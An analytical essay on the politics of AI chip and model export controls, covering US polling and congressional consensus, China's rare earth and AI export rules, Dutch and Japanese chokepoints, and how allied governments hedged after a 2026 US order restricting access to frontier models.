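Support for restrictions looks much weaker when a survey offers a neutral answer. In April 2025 Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether they approved of policies that "restrict China’s access to critical technologies, such as AI". Its *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) reports that 40 percent approved, 17 percent disapproved and 44 percent were neutral. Among those who took a side, 70 percent approved (39.7 ÷ 56.4), almost exactly the Chicago Council's figure. Both surveys may therefore reflect a public in which most people with an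 opinion favour restriction and many others have hardly thought about it.

In a poll by American Compass, a conservative think tank, 58 percent of respondents, including majorities in both parties, chose the strictest answer, a complete ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Younger respondents were more willing to allow sales of less advanced chips, which is close to the H200 policy.

General hostility to China does not fully explain these views. In a June 2025 survey, most Americans favoured more diplomatic cooperation with Beijing, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). The parties disagree sharply about other economic ties. OPB reported that three-quarters of Republicans wanted higher tariffs on Chinese goods while 83 percent of Democrats opposed them, and in the American Compass survey 58 percent of Democrats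 wanted to encourage Chinese investment. Technology restrictions are unusual in having majority support in both parties.

There is less evidence on sharing AI with allies. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. This is only indirect evidence of whether voters would give a British bank access to Mythos, but it suggests that the parties agree much less about allies than about China. Biden granted exemptions to allies and Trump refused to grant any, which fits that pattern.

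### Separating the president's party from relations with China

Neither the votes nor the polls can show whether controls depend more on the president's party or on relations between the US and China. A statistical study could compare licence decisions just before and just after a new party takes office, when relations have had little time to change. It would need to follow the same products and compare China with a country that is not a rival, such as India. As an invented example, if approvals for China fell from 80 to 70 percent after a handover while those for India fell from 90 to 86, four points of the Chinese decline could be due to something general, such as a staff shortage, and the other six would be specific to China. The study would also need a separate monthly measure of relations, in case a crisis coincided with the inauguration.

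Thousands of licence decisions would not make up for the small number of presidents. The White House has changed parties three times since 2015. If party made no difference and controls were equally likely to tighten or loosen each time, there would still be a one in eight chance that they moved in the predicted direction all three times. Researchers usually want the probability of a chance result to be below one in twenty, which would take five changes of party, and the fifth cannot happen before January 2033.

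### Whether the agreement will last

The Megaspeed scandal clearly affected public opinion. In late November, 60 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's part in returning Jensen Huang to Nvidia and 19 percent approved, according to YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described growing anti-Nvidia feeling in both parties in Congress. If support for export controls depends on anger at one executive, it could fade quickly.

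But the parties already agreed before the scandal. Large majorities in Congress voted for ECRA in 2018, for the model bill in 2024 and for the chip bills in early 2026, under presidents of both parties. Republican voters are also more opposed to technology sales than Democrats are, although a Republican president approved sales of the H200. Their support for a ban was 87 percent, and it should have been much lower if they had simply taken their views from Trump. Lawfare also described the bipartisan effort in Congress as a response to a president who had abandoned an existing consensus.

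The agreement that China should not have the best American chips therefore looks structural, in the sense that it follows from the rivalry and would probably weaken only if the rivalry did. Agreement on specific measures is much more fragile. Congress failed to pass the GAIN AI Act in an ordinary year, and the chip measures gained ground in 2026 with the help of a scandal. Members also have not yet had to vote on a control while China was withholding rare earths from American factories in response. If the Blackwell ban becomes law, its expiry in 2028 will be a good test, because Congress will have to decide whether to renew it and the scandal should have faded by then.

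## Evidence from other governments

Both American parties want to keep the best chips from China, which could be due to the rivalry between the two countries or to something peculiar to American politics. If a country's position drives its policy, other states that hold a chokepoint should restrict access to it much as the United States does, whatever their political system. China, the Netherlands and Japan have all held one in recent years and provide a comparison.

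### China's rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Its share of magnet production was about 50 percent in 2005.

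In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, China began requiring export licences for seven of these elements. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and customs administration issued the requirement in *Announcement No.18 of 2025*. Some car factories around the world had to cut output or close temporarily, according to the IEA's *2025 was the year when the risks of highly concentrated critical minerals*.

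China went further that October, less than two weeks after BIS issued its affiliates rule. The new controls covered five more elements, as well as goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths. A translation by CSET (2025), the Georgetown research centre, shows that foreign exporters would have had to give the next recipient a declaration of compliance. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article, pointed out that the United States had long controlled semiconductors made abroad in a similar way.

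After Trump and Xi Jinping met, China suspended the October controls for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). But the April 2025 licence requirement stayed in force throughout. China treated gallium, germanium and antimony similarly. The ministry suspended its ban on sales to the United States until 27 January but kept the ban on sales to American military users, according to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

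Xi was in power throughout, so these events cannot show what a change of leader would do. The same Chinese government both tightened and loosened controls in step with trade talks, as Trump's did. But China was largely responding to American measures, so some of this bargaining may be structural on both sides.

An earlier dispute suggests that China was willing to use this chokepoint before Xi took power. In 2010, under Hu Jintao, shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for weeks after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain. Beijing denied ordering an embargo.

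### China's controls on its own AI

China has no comparable chokepoint in AI, because its best models trail the American ones and its developers publish the weights of many of them. But it has restricted exports of AI technology since 2020. That August, three weeks after Trump signed an order against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, China restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

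A larger dispute began when Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. Chinese officials reviewed the sale under rules on export controls, technology transfer and investment abroad, and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo it (Caixin Global, 2026). By then China had reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country (Bloomberg, *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says*, 2026). Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

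Chinese officials also restricted people who had not tried to sell anything. Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes rules, in effect since July, that restrict sending technical staff to other countries or training people across borders in connection with prohibited exports. American deemed-export rules address a similar problem by limiting what foreign engineers can learn inside the United States.

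On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, listed the conditions under which a model's core technology would be restricted, any one of which is enough:

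- training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training
- the model ranks among the ten most capable in the world

The draft exempts technology that is already public. The new rules would therefore hardly affect DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a top-ten model with open weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, would need permission. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

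This closely resembles Biden's control on model weights, which used the same threshold and also exempted published weights and hosted models. Two rival governments with very different politics chose almost the same boundary, which suggests that the technology shapes what officials try to control. Both also had a commercial reason to exempt hosted models, since their companies earn money from foreign users.

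But China may have copied the American rule. The commerce ministry told reporters that it had consulted international practice, according to 荣. Earlier in 2026, Chinese researchers who drew up a list of 63 technologies to control argued that China's system lagged behind those of the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, according to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). If Beijing borrowed the threshold, the similarity is weak evidence that governments in this position independently reach the same policy.

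The reasons for the draft are also mixed. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the ministry called it routine and aimed at no particular country, and cited the danger of AI that writes malicious software. 荣 thought the Manus case was a major reason for the policy. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would have resembled the American order of June. The October draft left such limits out, so the two governments did not respond to the same technology with the same restriction.

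### Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals

The Netherlands holds a chokepoint through ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. But it has no military rivalry with China like America's, and its government let ASML's licence to sell one of the machines to China lapse only after American lobbying. In September 2023, after further negotiations with Washington, the government began requiring licences to export some of ASML's less advanced machines as well.

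Dutch ministers said these controls protected Dutch national security, and they may have believed it. In September 2024 the Netherlands also took over licensing of two older machine models that the United States had been controlling under US rules. This extended Dutch controls, but it also returned decisions about a Dutch company to the Dutch government. If the Dutch government had refused to cooperate, the United States could have tried to control the machines through its foreign direct product rule.

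The order of events suggests that American pressure mattered most. The Dutch government kept allowing ASML to service machines already in China, and the company continued to sell many older models there. In 2026, Congress was still considering the MATCH Act, which was meant to make allies adopt American limits. There would be little need for the act if allies had the same incentives as the United States.

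Japan did almost the reverse when it restricted exports to another American ally without being asked. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans it had used as forced labour during the Second World War. In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each export to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. Japanese companies made most of the world's supply, and South Korea's chipmakers depended on it.

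Japan cited weak South Korean export controls and a loss of trust, but its restrictions were widely seen as retaliation for the court ruling. The United States wanted its two allies to settle the dispute. South Korean factories kept running, while their owners looked for other suppliers and the South Korean government funded domestic production. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, proposed compensating the victims without money from Japanese companies. The same party had governed Japan throughout, so the relevant change of government was in South Korea.

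| State and chokepoint | Trigger | Measure | Result | Source of the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: rare earths | American tariffs, then the affiliates rule | Licences for seven elements; wider controls, later suspended | Factory stoppages; American concessions | Its own, provoked by Washington |
| Netherlands: lithography machines | American requests | A lapsed licence, then licences for more machines | China lacks the most advanced machines but bought many older ones | Mainly American pressure |
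| Japan: chemicals for chips | A court ruling on wartime labour | Separate licences for exports to South Korea | Korean substitutes; controls lifted after a settlement | Its own, against American wishes |

The simplest prediction is that states with chokepoints use them. This holds for China and Japan but not for the Netherlands, which acted mainly at another government's request. A chokepoint seems to give a government the ability to restrict exports, while the motive can come from a military rivalry, an ally or an old grievance. Japan's case is the hardest to explain by rivalry, and a different prime minister might well have kept the chemicals out of the dispute.

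American allies also have chokepoints they could use against the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists lithography systems, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory among the goods that the American industry gets from Europe, Japan and South Korea. It advises those governments not to use these goods to pressure the United States, because that would invite a confrontation.

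### What dependent governments said and paid for

The June 2026 order showed governments that rely on American AI how quickly they could lose access. Two days later, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said it was "never a good idea to have one option", Axios reported. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff another wake-up call. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and that European and American officials discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". An Emirati minister said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* that he wanted trusted partners to help set the controls.

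Officials can make such statements at little cost, so the money they commit is better evidence of what they expect.

| Government | What it said or sought after the order | Money and computing capacity | When it made the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Access to Mythos; a trusted-partner scheme | Up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven very large AI data centres | Tender opened in July 2026; first announced in February 2025 |
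| Britain | An exemption | £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit; £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan | April and June 2026 |
| Canada | More than one supplier | About C$2 billion for domestic computing | 2024 |
| United Arab Emirates | A role for trusted partners | A large AI campus in Abu Dhabi; matching investment in American data centres | May 2025 |

Most of these commitments predate the order. The European Union opened its tender seven weeks after the order, but Brookings points out that the EU had set a €20 billion target for these data centres in early 2025 and that the public commitment has since fallen. The tender is meant to attract at least €20 billion of private investment, which companies have yet to promise. Chandler cites Britain's programmes as signs that its government already understood the problem. The order therefore seems to have changed governments' statements much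 more than their spending, at least in the first few months.

Their ordinary purchases also continued to favour American suppliers. Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud company, told Chandler that the British government spent 90 percent of its cloud budget with the large American providers. Boost has an interest in winning some of that business, but he could cite recent contracts with Amazon and Google worth hundreds of millions of pounds. Even programmes intended to reduce dependence often rely on American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips.

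The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains in late June, while the Commerce Department was still restricting Fable and most access to Mythos. France had at first opposed joining. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter barring signatories from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. Brookings noted that the wording was broad enough to cover a partnership among allies that had nothing to do with China.

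Some governments may be able to trade computing capacity for access, as Leicht proposed in *Cut Off*. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he added that the developer should promise in return to release its models in the host country at the same time as in the United States. He thought developers would be interested in a gigawatt of capacity built within one to two years. The Emirates could not demand such terms because they had already struggled to persuade the US government to let them import the chips.

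Leicht preferred agreements with companies because the US government could link a deal to unrelated disputes. In December 2025, the government brought food standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. But his proposal would not have helped in June, because Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone, which would not have broken a promise to treat foreign and American customers equally. For a restricted model such as Mythos, Leicht expected the US government to also demand security standards and scrutiny of links to China.

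### Why hedging does not reveal the cause

These governments evidently believe that Washington may restrict AI again. Their belief is not independent evidence of why Washington restricted it in June, because most of them learned about the order from the same public events as everyone else. Some officials also had other reasons to sound alarmed, such as winning support for domestic industry.

Hedging is sensible whichever explanation is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing access would cost a country 100 and that a back-up would prevent the entire loss. If every American president has a 10 percent chance of cutting off access in a given year, the expected loss is 10 a year. If only some presidents would do it, with a 20 percent chance each year, and they govern half the time, the average is also 10:

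0.5 × 0.20 × 100 = 10

A back-up that costs 8 a year is worth buying in both cases, so a government can act without knowing whether the problem lies with the United States in general or with Donald Trump in particular.

Uncertainty can also justify waiting. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) examines how South Korea, Singapore and India deal with the rivalry between the United States and China. She describes them as delaying commitments, cooperating selectively and keeping access to several suppliers, because a country that chooses too early may be stuck with the wrong technology or partner. Signing Pax Silica while paying for European data centres fits this pattern.

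The time an investment takes to complete could be better evidence of what a government believes. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about 31 months after the June order. Leicht's benchmark for building a large data centre is 18 to 24 months, so one could be finished in time to be useful even to a government that blamed the restrictions on Trump alone. A four-year project to build a frontier model would finish after he had left office, so a government that paid for one would probably expect the restrictions to outlast him. No group of allies has funded such a project, but this may be due to its cost more than to confidence that the next president will lift the restrictions.

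### Whether restrictions weaken the American position

Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, thinks the June order damaged the influence that made it possible. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) compares the order to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to them, which alarmed foreigners and encouraged them to look for other suppliers. European courts later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry adds that some 46 countries are now funding about 135 sovereign AI projects.

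The comparison also supports the opposite view. Thirteen years after Snowden's disclosures, European governments still buy much of their cloud computing from American companies, so distrust can last a long time without causing customers to leave. The number of sovereign projects is a poor guide to their size, and governments must have started many of them before June.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* expected a slower erosion in response to Biden's rule, with middle-tier countries drifting away and building technology that was adequate but not the best. The rule also gave them a reason to favour open models, since it did not control published weights. Chinese open models are one such alternative, and Leicht told Axios that they would be an attractive back-up for some uses. Shamir thought that most European users did not need Fable and that European public services did not yet depend heavily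 on American models. If so, restricting access early is risky for Washington, because foreign customers can still build their systems around something else.

China's experience with rare earths gives some idea of how quickly customers can reduce their dependence on a dominant supplier. Its controls made substitutes more profitable, and the IEA found in 2026 that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Governments' financing commitments for new critical mineral projects more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion. Over the same period, China's share of rare earth refining fell from 90 to 85 percent, and it could fall to 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects stay on schedule, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. At that share, China would still dominate the market after more than a decade of effort by its customers.

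Replacing American AI at the frontier would cost far more. Leicht estimated for 80,000 Hours that a group of allies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model. That is $125 billion a year, the amount Shamir says Meta plans to invest in 2026, and he notes that Meta's models still fall short of the best. The European tender would total €30 billion (about $35 billion) even if all the private money arrived. Leicht thought the richer democracies could afford the $500 billion together, but he doubted that any treasury would agree to pay its share.

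A government could try to save money by staying a few months behind the leading models and publishing the results. Leicht objected that this would either cost almost as much as leading or depend on studying and imitating the best American models. If it depended on American models, restrictions would make substitutes harder to build while making them more desirable. Models a few months behind would also be little help to a government that feared the advantage Americans might gain in that time.

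The influence Washington loses therefore depends on what it withholds. A company that uses AI to answer customers' letters can manage with an open model three months behind the best, so threatening to cut it off achieves little. A bank that needs to find flaws in its software before attackers do has a stronger reason to want the latest model, and advanced chips are harder still to replace. A government that wanted to preserve its influence would mainly restrict these uses and chips, and avoid cutting off ordinary customers. The June order did the opposite, so it is hard to explain as a calculated use of the American position.
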